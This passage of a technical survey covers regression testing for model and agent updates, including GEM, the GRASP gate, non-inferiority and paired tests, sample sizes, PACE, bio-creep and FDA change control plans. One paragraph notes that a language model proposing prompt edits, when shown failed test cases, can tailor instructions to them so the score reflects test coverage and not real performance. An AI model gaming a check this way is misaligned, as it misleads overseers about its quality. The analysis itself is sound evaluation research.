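A gate tests a finished candidate. A developer can instead build the limit into training, so that it shapes the candidate from the start. Xie and colleagues wrote this down as a problem of constrained optimisation: minimise the training loss, subject to a negative flip rate of zero or, less strictly, of at most C. They could not train a model on it directly. Flips are rare, and a count of them has no useful gradient, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it exactly as it was. They therefore replaced the count with the divergence between the old and new answer probabilities, $R_{soft}$, and moved the limit into the loss:

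$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \alpha\,(C - R_{soft})$$

For a fixed α, the term αC does not depend on the weights, so it has no effect on training. The limit therefore becomes a penalty, with the same weakness as the one in elastic weight consolidation. When Xie and colleagues used this penalty while retraining BERT with a new seed, the average flip rate over seven tasks fell from 4.3% to 3.0%, but the rate rose on two of them.

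Before training begins, Wang and colleagues choose which directions may change. They exclude directions that would change a layer's output on general text too much, or that would help the new task too little relative to that change. The selection stays fixed throughout training. The procedure does not check whether the finished model still answers old questions correctly.

Such constraints and gates complement each other. A constraint can lead training to a better candidate, while a gate can only reject a bad one after the developer has produced it. But a gate measures correct answers directly, and these constraints can't restrain a change to a prompt because they need gradients or weights.

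### Gradient episodic memory

Gradient episodic memory, which corrects training steps that would raise the loss on stored old examples, starts from an explicit bound. Let $M_k$ be the examples stored from an earlier task k. While the network learns task t, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato require that

$$\ell(f_\theta, M_k) \le \ell(f_\theta^{t-1}, M_k) \quad\text{for all } k<t$$

Here ℓ is the average loss on the stored examples, $f_\theta$ is the network during training and $f_\theta^{t-1}$ is the network at the end of the previous task. This is the per-task criterion with a margin of zero, applied to loss instead of accuracy. It allows loss on an old task to fall, so the network can get better at that task while learning a new one, which a penalty that holds old outputs fixed would prevent.

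Checking the requirement directly would mean keeping the old network for comparison. The method instead checks each training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new example and $g_k$ the gradient of the loss on $M_k$. The first-order change in the old loss is then $-\eta\langle g, g_k\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the inner product, so the old loss does not rise, to first order, as long as

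$$\langle g, g_k\rangle \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } k<t$$

If the inequality holds for every old task, training takes the step unchanged. If it fails for some task, the method replaces g with the closest vector $\tilde g$ that satisfies all the inequalities. With a single old task, this projection is

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{\langle g, g_k\rangle}{\langle g_k, g_k\rangle}\, g_k$$

Suppose g = (3, 1) and $g_k$ = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −2, so the step would raise the old loss by about 2η. The projection gives $\tilde g$ = (2, 2), which has an inner product of zero with $g_k$. The projected step leaves the old loss almost unchanged, but it lowers the new loss by about 8η instead of 10η.

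With several old tasks, a correction for one can violate the inequality for another, so the method enforces all the inequalities together. The calculation has one unknown per old task, so it had at most 19 unknowns in experiments with 20 tasks, even though one of the networks had 1.1 million weights. Most of the extra computation comes from calculating a gradient for every old task at every step.

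The inequality offers the least protection when the network is exactly at the minimum of an old task's loss, though a developer might expect the most protection there. At that point $g_k$ is zero, so every step satisfies the inequality, and the damage comes entirely from curvature, which the method does not account for. After the first step, $g_k$ is no longer zero and the projection begins to work, but each later step can still add a little second-order damage.

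The method worked well on small tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 86% and backward transfer was +5 points, compared with 55% and −19 points for elastic weight consolidation. With five passes per task, backward transfer was −2 points, so performance on old tasks got slightly worse on average, even though the method's rule was meant to allow no loss.

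Storing more examples helped. On a set of small photographs, final accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored examples to 65.4% with 5,120.

### The acceptance rule in GRASP

In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) apply a gate to text updates. Their agent, tested mainly on tasks with electronic health records, keeps a small library of written skills. After each batch of tasks, a language model proposes up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing a skill. The gate then tests each edited library on a probe set of up to 36 earlier tasks. The agent had failed half of these tasks and passed the other half when it last ran them.

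Those results may come from an older version of the library, so GRASP first runs the incumbent on the probe set again. This gives two baseline counts:

- F₀ is the number of previously failing cases that the incumbent now passes.
- R₀ is the number of previously passing cases that the incumbent now fails.

F(c) and R(c) are the same counts for candidate c. The gate accepts the candidate only if

$$(F(c)-F_0)-(R(c)-R_0)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad R(c)\le R_0$$

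F(c) − F₀ is the candidate's extra successes among the previously failing cases, and R(c) − R₀ is its extra failures among the previously passing ones. The first minus the second is the change in the total number of probe cases the agent gets right, so the left inequality requires a higher total score than the incumbent's. The right inequality bounds regressions by requiring the candidate to fail no more of the previously passing cases than the incumbent did in its fresh run.

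If F₀ = 2 and R₀ = 1, for example, four candidates would fare as follows:

| F(c) | R(c) | Net gain | R(c) ≤ R₀? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 5 | Yes | Accept |
| 12 | 2 | 9 | No | Reject |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Accept |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Reject |

The candidate with the largest net gain fails because of a single extra regression. If several candidates pass, GRASP takes the one with the highest gain. If that candidate fails any previously passing case, the language model tries to write a narrower version, which replaces the original only if it scores higher and meets the bound. In five runs on one benchmark, an average of 1.3 of the four candidates per batch met the regression bound, and the gate accepted nothing in 36% of batches.

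A regression caused by an invalid action, such as a malformed request to the records system, counts twice in the net gain but once in the regression bound. Moll and colleagues wanted to discourage such errors while keeping the bound an ordinary count.

They describe the rule as allowing "no new regression", but it limits how many cases fail and not which ones. Suppose the incumbent fails only case A among the previously passing cases. A candidate that repairs A and breaks B also has one failure, so it meets the bound, although users who relied on B have lost something. To rule this out, the gate would have to compare the cases themselves and require that

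$$\{\text{cases that fail under } c\} \subseteq \{\text{cases that fail under the incumbent}\}$$

The other half of the probe set has a second gap. The F₀ cases are labeled "failing" from an earlier run, but the incumbent now passes them. If a candidate breaks two of these and fixes six others, its net gain is four and R(c) does not change. Those two are regressions by any ordinary definition, but the hard limit does not apply to them.

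### Zero tolerance when outputs are random

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time even though nothing has changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to flaky tests in ordinary software.

Suppose that each of GRASP's 18 previously passing cases has a 95% chance of passing on any run, independently of the others. An unchanged system then fails at least one of them with probability

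$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 0.60$$

A rule that allows no failures would therefore reject a harmless update 60% of the time. GRASP reduces this problem by rerunning the incumbent, which can also fail by chance. But even if the two are equally reliable, the candidate still has more failures than the incumbent in about a third of comparisons. A candidate that fixes many failing cases and is just as reliable on the cases that already passed would face the same chance of rejection.

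The rule also errs in the other direction. Consider a candidate that never passes one of the 18 cases and is as reliable as before on the other 17. Under the same assumptions, the regression bound gives these results:

| Regression bound | Harmless candidate fails it | Candidate with one destroyed case meets it |
|---|---|---|
| R(c) = 0 | 60% | 0% |
| R(c) ≤ R₀ | 33% | 35% |
| R(c) ≤ R₀ + 1 | 11% | 68% |

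GRASP's bound thus accepts the damaged candidate about as often as it rejects the harmless one. Allowing one extra failure rejects fewer good updates but accepts most of the damaged ones. With a single run of 18 cases, no limit makes both errors rare, so making them rare requires more evidence.

These figures are sensitive to the pass rate. If each case passes 99.5% of the time, the fresh-run comparison stops a harmless candidate only 8% of the time. Moll and colleagues run their agents at temperature 0, which makes the model choose the most probable token. This should remove most of the randomness, but some remains. In their measurements, the average number of episodes per run in which an unchanged model ran out of its allowed actions varied between 5.7 and 7.0, which they attribute to random decoding.

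In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured how misleading a single run can be. He asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each, and counted a question as changed only if its pass rate moved by more than the measurement error. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but 11.0% of questions had improved and 10.3% had got worse. He then compared these results with one run of each model at temperature 0. The single runs missed 42% of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the 329 questions that appeared to change in the single runs had not reliably changed.

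The ten repeated runs used a temperature of 0.7, so some of the disagreement comes from the difference in temperature. A flip at temperature 0 is a real change, not noise, if users also run the system at that temperature. But when a system samples its answers, a case can become much more likely to fail and still pass when tested.

*AgentAssay* (2026) concludes that the question for such systems is whether a case passes with sufficient probability. The criterion "no newly failed case" then becomes a bound on each case's pass rate:

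$$p_{new,i} \ge p_{old,i} - m \quad\text{for every case } i$$

If a bound allows a case's pass rate to drop by at most ten points, a case that falls from 95% to 80% breaks it, even though the case would still pass most single tests. Checking the bound requires estimating both pass rates from repeated runs, and a smaller margin requires more runs.

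## The evidence needed to accept one update

Because the probe set is a sample, a candidate's measured loss can be smaller than its true loss. Suppose a developer tolerates a loss of two percentage points, but a candidate's true loss is four. If the candidate and the current version differ in correctness on about 10% of cases, and the probe set holds 200 cases drawn at random, the measured loss will be two points or less about one time in five. A gate that only compares the measured loss with the two-point limit will then accept the candidate. To bound the true loss, the gate has to allow for sampling error, and doing so can take well over a thousand cases.

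### Better, or not much worse

A superiority test checks whether the candidate is better than the incumbent, while a non-inferiority test checks whether any loss is smaller than the margin. Each test starts from the opposite of what it is meant to show and accepts the candidate only if the results would be unlikely under that assumption. For non-inferiority, the starting assumption is that the candidate is unacceptably worse (*Beyond Point Estimates*, 2026).

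Let $\hat\Delta$ be the candidate's measured accuracy minus the incumbent's, s the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) and ε the margin. With a 5% risk of false acceptance, the two rules are

$$\text{superiority: } \hat\Delta - 1.645\,s > 0 \qquad\quad \text{non-inferiority: } \hat\Delta - 1.645\,s > -\varepsilon$$

If the measured gain is 0.5 points and the standard error is 0.8, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is about −0.8 points. The candidate meets a margin that allows a two-point regression, but the test has not shown that it is better. That may be good enough if the candidate is cheaper to run.

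*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a two-point margin for accuracy, which it treats as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. Two points is also the smallest margin its paired comparisons could resolve, but the smallest margin a test can resolve may be larger than users can tolerate.

Showing that an update improves the overall score does not limit how much worse it can do on any one old task, because gains on other tasks can offset that loss in the average. More data of the same kind only makes the overall gain more certain. To protect a particular task, the developer needs a separate non-inferiority test on it.

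A common mistake is to accept a candidate because a test found no significant harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare this rule with two others. In a worked example, the true loss is 20 points, the margin five and the standard error ten. In a simulation with 32 tasks and 512 cases per task, the loss on one task exceeds a two-point margin by only 0.2 points. The harmful candidate passes this often:

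| Rule | Accepts if | Worked example | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | $\hat\Delta \ge -\varepsilon$ | 7% | 41% |
| No detected harm | $\hat\Delta + 1.645\,s \ge -\varepsilon$ | 56% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | $\hat\Delta - 1.645\,s \ge -\varepsilon$ | 0.1% | 2.6% |

The 7% follows from the example's assumptions, and the simulation used exact versions of the two statistical tests. Weaker evidence makes the "no detected harm" rule easier to pass, because a noisy test rarely detects anything, but it makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, so a developer with too little data keeps the incumbent.

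If a candidate must pass the test on every task, each test can use the full 5% error rate, because a harmful candidate passes the test on the task it damages at most 5% of the time. But requiring every pass also rejects more harmless candidates. One with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests passes all four only 41% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also applied a stricter non-inferiority gate to small networks that classify handwritten digits, with a three-point margin and 35 to 37 test cases per digit. The gate rejected every candidate, including a group that was more accurate on average than the incumbent.

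The 5% error rate also depends on the developer choosing the candidate before looking at the test results. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error rate by the number of candidates reduced that share to 3.0%.

### Paired comparison

Testing both versions on the same cases removes much of the noise, because hard cases are hard for both. Only the discordant pairs, the cases that exactly one version gets right, help show which version is better. Each is a win if the candidate is right and a loss if the incumbent is.

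Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use an exact test of superiority based on these counts. If the candidate is no better, each discordant pair is at most as likely to be a win as a coin is to land heads. For W wins among M discordant pairs, the test therefore calculates

$$p = \Pr\{\text{Binomial}(M, \tfrac12) \ge W\}$$

and accepts the candidate if p is at most the permitted error rate. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the candidate fixed nine and broke eight, so p is exactly 0.5. Nine wins and one loss would give 0.011.

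Small probe sets contain few discordant pairs. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that a two-sided exact test needs at least six, all in the same direction, to show a significant difference at the 5% level. Its own 60-task suite was suited only to detecting differences of about 15 points or more. According to *Qistas* (2026), an evaluation protocol for fairness, a test needs about 30 discordant pairs to detect a three-to-one split reliably. The choice of test also matters a little. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact test is considerably less likely to detect a real difference than the usual approximate test or the mid-p variant.

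### How many cases a decision needs

The required number of cases follows from the size of the sampling error. Score each case +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the measured difference $\hat\Delta$. If d is the share of discordant cases and Δ the true difference, each score has variance d − Δ². For a small difference this is nearly d, so over n cases

$$s \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

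Suppose the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent. To pass the non-inferiority test, its measured difference must be at least $z_\alpha$ standard errors above −ε, where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The measured difference varies around zero. For it to clear that threshold with 80% probability, known as 80% power, the threshold must lie another $z_\beta$ = 0.842 standard errors below zero. The margin therefore has to equal $(z_\alpha+z_\beta)\,s$, which gives

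$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With d = 0.10 and a two-point margin, n is 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 1,550 cases. Other values give:

| Share of cases that are discordant | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 309 | 1,240 |
| 10% | 247 | 1,550 | 6,180 |
| 20% | 495 | 3,090 | 12,400 |

The approximation is rough for the smallest numbers. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 described earlier changed correctness on almost 21% of cases, so checking it against a one-point margin would take about 12,800 cases.

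The calculation also assumes that the candidate's true performance is unchanged. If the candidate is really one point worse, which a two-point margin allows, it is only one point from the limit and needs about 6,200 cases for the same chance of acceptance. A candidate that is really two points better needs about 390.

Without pairing, the developer would need more cases. If both versions are 80% accurate and are tested on separate cases, the variance is 0.32 instead of 0.10, and each version needs about 4,950 cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the paired and unpaired formulas on 40 comparisons between language models and found that pairing typically reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Even so, the tests were too small to detect 11 of the 40 differences with 80% power, including all seven differences of two points or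 less.

A test can be too small even with hundreds of cases. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed coding models on 542 tasks with a three-point margin. At two of the three model sizes with reported results, the adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. By the formula, 542 tasks give 80% power at this margin only if the versions differ on less than about 8% of them.

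The formula treats cases as independent, though questions on the same subject often improve or get worse together. For one pair of models in Kotawala's study, the required number rose from 432 to 13,621 after he allowed for this, because the gap between them was concentrated in certain subjects. The formula also needs a value for d, which the developer must estimate from earlier updates or a pilot test. Wu and colleagues give a safer bound that assumes nothing about d:

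$$n > \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

Here α is the error rate and β is the accepted chance of missing a real gain. For a true gain of two points, with the same error rate and power as before, the formula requires about 45,000 cases. Most of the increase from 1,550 comes from allowing that the versions might disagree on every case.

### No failures in 18 cases

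GRASP, the gate for written skills described earlier, checks each candidate on up to 18 cases that the agent previously passed. A candidate that fails none of them may still break many others. Let r be the true regression rate, the share of all such cases that the candidate would break. If the 18 cases are a random sample, the chance that none of them fails is $(1-r)^{18}$. This chance is still 5% when

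$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/18} \approx 0.153$$

A test with no failures rules out, with 95% confidence, only regression rates above about 15%. This limit comes from the choice of cases, so it remains even if the agent's outputs are perfectly repeatable. To rule out a rate above 2%, the developer would need 149 cases without a failure, and to rule out a rate above 1%, 299.

Moll and colleagues balance the probe set across task types, which makes it less likely to miss a task type entirely. But they draw it from the agent's recent episodes, so it may not represent what users ask later.

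### Test conditions with guaranteed error

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, brought the automatic testing of every code change, known as continuous integration, to machine learning. In ease.ml/ci, the developer writes a condition using the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of predictions that changed, for instance

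$$a_{new}-a_{old} > 0.02 \pm 0.01 \quad\text{and}\quad d_{pred} < 0.10 \pm 0.01$$

A developer might require an update to gain more than two points and change fewer than 10% of predictions, with each measured to within one point. The developer also sets the probability that the measurements are this accurate, such as 99.99%. A program then calculates how many test cases it needs.

If a measurement falls too close to its threshold, the result is "unknown". The developer decides in advance whether to treat unknown results as failures, which prevents false acceptances, or as passes, which prevents false rejections. If the threshold for the gain is negative, treating unknowns as failures gives a non-inferiority test, and treating them as passes gives the "no detected harm" rule. Renggli and colleagues report that users wanted unknowns to fail when they required steady improvement, but to pass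 when they limited changed predictions.

The limit on changed predictions also bounds regressions, because a case can regress only if its prediction changes. If at most 10% of predictions change, at most 10% of cases can regress. The bound is loose and applies to the whole test set, so all the regressions could be in one old task. The language has no variable for accuracy on a single task.

Guarantees this strong require many labelled cases. Measuring a single accuracy to within one percentage point at 99.99% reliability takes about 46,000 by the simplest bound. Comparing two accuracies for each of 32 successive versions takes about 267,000, even if the developers never see the results. Knowing that at most 10% of predictions change cuts the 267,000 to about 29,000, because the difference in accuracy then has a small variance.

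Renggli and colleagues reduce labeling further by having people label only the cases on which the two models disagree. Testing one new version then takes about 2,200 labels, or roughly three hours at five seconds each, though both models must still run on about 22,000 cases. The approximate formula gives a similar total, about 20,800, for a one-point margin, a 0.01% error rate and 80% power. The difference between 1,550 and 22,000 is therefore mostly due to the smaller margin and the much lower risk of error.

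An evaluation of ease.ml/ci used eight successive versions of a model that recognises emotions in messages, with 5,509 test cases. The simplest bound would have required 44,268 test cases. Under each of three similar acceptance conditions, the seventh version stayed in place instead of being replaced by the eighth, in line with the models' accuracy on the test set.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that the gate can accept an update without any labels when the two versions disagree on fewer cases than the tolerance allows, because the loss must then also be within the tolerance. With a one-point tolerance, 56% of the tests in which the update was within the tolerance needed no labels. Where disagreement was above one point, the method used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case.

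Most of these updates were small changes to classifiers. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) points out that a useful update is supposed to change decisions, so its overall disagreement with the old version cannot be small. The method also relies on identical answers receiving identical scores, so it suits labels and exact answers better than free text, where two versions rarely use the same words.

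### Betting on discordant pairs

A test with a fixed number of cases wastes effort when the difference is obvious. But a developer who checks an ordinary test after every case, and accepts the candidate the first time it passes, will accept too many bad candidates. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) gives a rule that allows early stopping without this problem.

PACE starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate at each discordant pair. Wealth grows by half after a win and halves after a loss. After W wins and L losses it is

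$$E = 1.5^{W} \times 0.5^{L}$$

The gate accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, since $1.5^8$ is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. If the cases run out before that, the incumbent stays.

If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, and average wealth cannot rise above its starting value of 1. If wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, a gambler who stopped there would average more than 1, which is impossible. The gate therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is no better, however often it checks the results. This limit applies to each candidate separately, so false acceptances can still add up over many updates.

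With this stake, small improvements are hard to confirm. If the candidate wins a share q of discordant pairs, wealth tends to grow only if

$$q\ln 1.5 + (1-q)\ln 0.5 > 0$$

which means q must exceed about 63%. When 10% of cases are discordant, that corresponds to a gain of 2.6 points. A candidate with a true gain of two points wins 60% of discordant pairs, and has less than an even chance of acceptance even with unlimited cases. A stake of 20% would suit it better and would typically reach 20 after about 150 discordant pairs, or 1,500 cases. This is close to the 1,550 from the fixed-size formula.

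ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Another language model proposed edits to the system prompt, and the gate judged them on 40 school mathematics problems. In one experiment, he planted a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove for a large gain. In the other, no large gain was available and the model sampled its answers at random. He compared PACE with a greedy rule that accepts any increase in the measured score, and counted an accepted edit as false if it brought no gain on 120 fresh problems:

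| Experiment | Model | Greedy: edits accepted per run | Greedy: share false | Greedy: accuracy change (points) | PACE: edits accepted per run | PACE: accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Planted fault | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| No large gain | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No large gain | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | −1 |
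| No large gain | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

With the planted fault, PACE accepted only the one real improvement in every run and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule. But a paired test of fixed size made the same decisions on average, so requiring strong paired evidence mattered more than the betting. PACE's 20-point advantage over the greedy rule on the 3B model is uncertain because the greedy results varied widely between runs.

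The experiments provide little evidence about modest improvements. If the gate uses each of the 40 problems once, it can accept a candidate only if the candidate is at least eight problems ahead, or 20% of the probe set. A planted gain of 57 points easily meets this threshold, but a real gain of five points almost never would. When ZayxShawn made the planted fault milder, so that the true gain was about 18 points, PACE gained 14 on average, while the greedy rule gained 18 but also accepted some harmful edits.

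This is a small study by one independent researcher, with three to five runs per setting, one model family and one proposer. Tests on a second set of arithmetic problems and on science questions gave a similar pattern. The count of false edits is uncertain, because a check on 120 problems has a standard error of nearly three percentage points when 10% are discordant.

PACE tests superiority but does not bound regressions. Three losses followed by thirteen wins bring wealth to 24, so the gate accepts the candidate even if all three losses come from one old skill that the update destroyed.

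Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, run four bets together to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or changed it by no more than a tolerance. A language model first judges all the answers, and the method uses its judgements to choose which cases people should label. Because the human labels correct the estimate, mistakes by the judge don't raise the method's error rate above its limit.

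If the method rarely checks the cases on which the judge is almost certain, a surprising label on one of them could wipe out the accumulated wealth, so every bet has to stay small. Zhou and colleagues therefore label such cases more often than the usual approach does. In their tests on question answering and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this required fewer human labels than the alternatives. Their method bases its decision on average accuracy over a pool of cases, so a developer who wants to protect one old skill has to run it only on cases that test that skill.

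## Regressions that accumulate over many accepted updates

Limiting the loss from each update does not limit the total loss over many updates. Suppose a system starts at 90% on an old task, and each of ten updates lowers its score by one point. If the gate compares every candidate with the version it would replace and tolerates a loss of one point, all ten pass and the system ends at 80%. In general, K accepted updates with a margin of m points can lower the score by up to Km points. A larger probe set does not help, because the gate already measures each loss correctly and each loss is within the margin.

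### Three baselines

The losses add up because the reference point moves down with the system. A developer can instead compare the candidate with the original version, or with the best version so far. If $a_0$ is the original's accuracy and $a_k$ the latest version's, the three rules are

$$\text{latest: } a_{new} \ge a_k - m \qquad \text{original: } a_{new} \ge a_0 - m \qquad \text{best: } a_{new} \ge \max_{j\le k} a_j - m$$

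With a margin of one point, they give these verdicts:

| Accuracy of versions so far | Candidate | Against the latest | Against the original | Against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 89 | 88 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 90, 95 | 89 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| 90, 95, 94 | 93 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 90, 95 | 94 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Comparing each candidate with the original system prevents a slow decline below the starting level, but a single update can still erase everything the system has gained since. Comparing it with the best version so far is the strictest test, since any candidate that passes it also passes the other two. Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting in the same way, as the drop from the best score a task ever had.

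The strictest rule can also block good updates. The highest measured score is probably partly due to luck. If the gate stores that score instead of rerunning the version that earned it, it may compare candidates with a level that no version really reached. With several old tasks, the best scores may also come from different versions, in which case a candidate has to come close to all of them at once.

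None of the three rules protects individual cases if it is applied only to average accuracy. Suppose a system gets 50 of 100 cases right, and each of ten updates fixes five of the other cases and breaks four of the original 50. Accuracy rises by one point each time, so all three rules accept every update. After the ten updates, the system gets 60 cases right but gets 40 of the original 50 wrong. A limit of four broken cases per update would not have prevented this, so the developer would also have to count broken cases relative to the original version.

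### Bio-creep in medical software

Statisticians call the same problem in drug trials bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved, the approved drugs can get steadily worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; published in *Biometrics* in 2021) studied this problem in software that learns. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a plan agreed in advance, but had not specified what rule the plan should use to approve an update.

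Their simulated software diagnoses a disease. They score it on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it is no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one. They compared six policies:

- *Blind* approves every update.
- *Fixed* never updates.
- *Reset* tests each candidate against the latest approved version, with a 5% error rate.
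- *Baseline* tests each candidate against the original version, with the same error rate.
- *BAC*, for "bad approval count", tests each candidate against every version approved so far and limits errors over a stretch of time.
- *BABR*, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", does the same but tolerates more errors when the software keeps improving.

In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Any single update can look like a fair trade, but two in a row lose 1.25 points on both measures. In the second, candidates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Final sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs, was as follows (specificity was nearly the same):

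| Policy | Steady decline (%) | Improvement, then swings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 |

Reset lost about seven points on both measures in the first simulation, more than the five-point margin in any single test. Baseline prevented that decline, but in the second simulation it approved many of the declining versions because they were still better than the original. Reset and Baseline each did well in one simulation and badly in the other, while BAC and BABR did well in both, which matters because developers rarely know in advance which kind of candidates to expect.

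Blind, Reset and Baseline have no guarantee that covers a whole sequence of updates. For BAC, Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. They prove that the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds is at most 0.2, so the chance of one or more is at most 20%. BAC tests a candidate against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure, so it can run each test at the full error rate instead of dividing that rate among the tests.

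BABR limits a ratio of bad approvals to new benchmarks, where a benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues divided by new benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

The stricter policies mainly delayed improvements. When the software retrained on a growing dataset, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity between 95.2% and 95.8%. But averaged over the run, sensitivity was 82.5% with BAC, 84.0% with Reset and 92.2% with Blind, which approved improvements immediately.

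The proofs assume that patients and data stay the same over time. In a simulation where the better of two versions changed from period to period, BAC averaged about 2.4 points less than never updating. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for approval rules that still control errors when the data change. BAC and BABR also cannot control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing average performance over the whole run. For a regulator who wants both lasting control and quick approval of good updates, Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years while an automatic gate handles the updates in between.

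### What FDA asks of a change plan

FDA has since turned its proposal into guidance on the "predetermined change control plan". A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, describing the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

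Under FDA's December 2024 edition, the plan should give the study design, performance measures, statistical tests, and acceptance criteria fixed in advance for each planned change. The tests should compare the modified device with both the original device and the last modified version, and the plan should describe the cumulative impact of all the changes. If a change fails its criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change. It may retest only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

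The device should also keep meeting any specification that the change was not meant to alter but might affect. The law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the 2025 edition lists the same check, along with acceptance criteria and statistical plans.

FDA sets no general non-inferiority margin. In one example from its guidance, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms. The retrained monitor's sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's, but FDA writes that margin as "z%" and leaves the number to the manufacturer's plan.

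The two comparisons fix the flaw that made Reset fail, but they still let a device lose its later improvements. Suppose both use a one-point margin, and a device rises from 90% to 95%. Six further updates that lose one point each would take it to 89%, and each would pass both comparisons. A manufacturer can prevent this by adding a comparison with the best version so far.

Devices built on language models may need further rules. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after they reach the market.

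### Reusing one test set

A gate that runs many times usually reuses the same cases, because labelled cases are expensive. Each use makes the next result less trustworthy. Suppose 20 candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, and each differs from it in correctness on 10% of cases. On 200 cases the standard error is about 2.2 points, so if the errors are independent, the highest-scoring candidate will seem about four points better than the incumbent. If it becomes the incumbent, an equally good candidate will seem about four points worse on the same cases. The gate now favours edits that improve results on those 200 cases, whether or not they help elsewhere.

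The problem is worse if whoever proposes the edits can see the test results. A language model that is shown the failed cases can write an instruction for each one. The score then measures how well the prompt covers the test set rather than how well it performs on new cases. Similarly, an edit can leave the tested old cases intact while breaking others of the same kind.

ZayxShawn points out that a larger test set only postpones the problem, because its noise shrinks with the square root of its size while the number of comparisons keeps growing. Using new test cases for every decision would solve the problem, but an agent that improves itself unattended rarely has a supply of them.

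Two methods from 2015 make a test set last longer by revealing less about it. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork and colleagues keep a training set, which the developer may inspect, and a hidden test set. If a model scores about the same on both, the developer sees only the training score. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the developer sees the test score with random noise added. The developer can see only a limited number of these noisy test scores.

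Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* was designed for public competitions, in which entrants repeatedly submit models and adapt to the scores. It reports a new score only if a model beats the best so far by a set amount, and otherwise repeats the old best score. Entrants therefore learn nothing from small lucky gains. A gate can apply this idea by reporting only whether it accepted the candidate, though this gives the proposer less help in finding a better one. Feng and colleagues note that neither method can evaluate an update that needs information nobody collected for the old test cases, such as an additional blood measurement.

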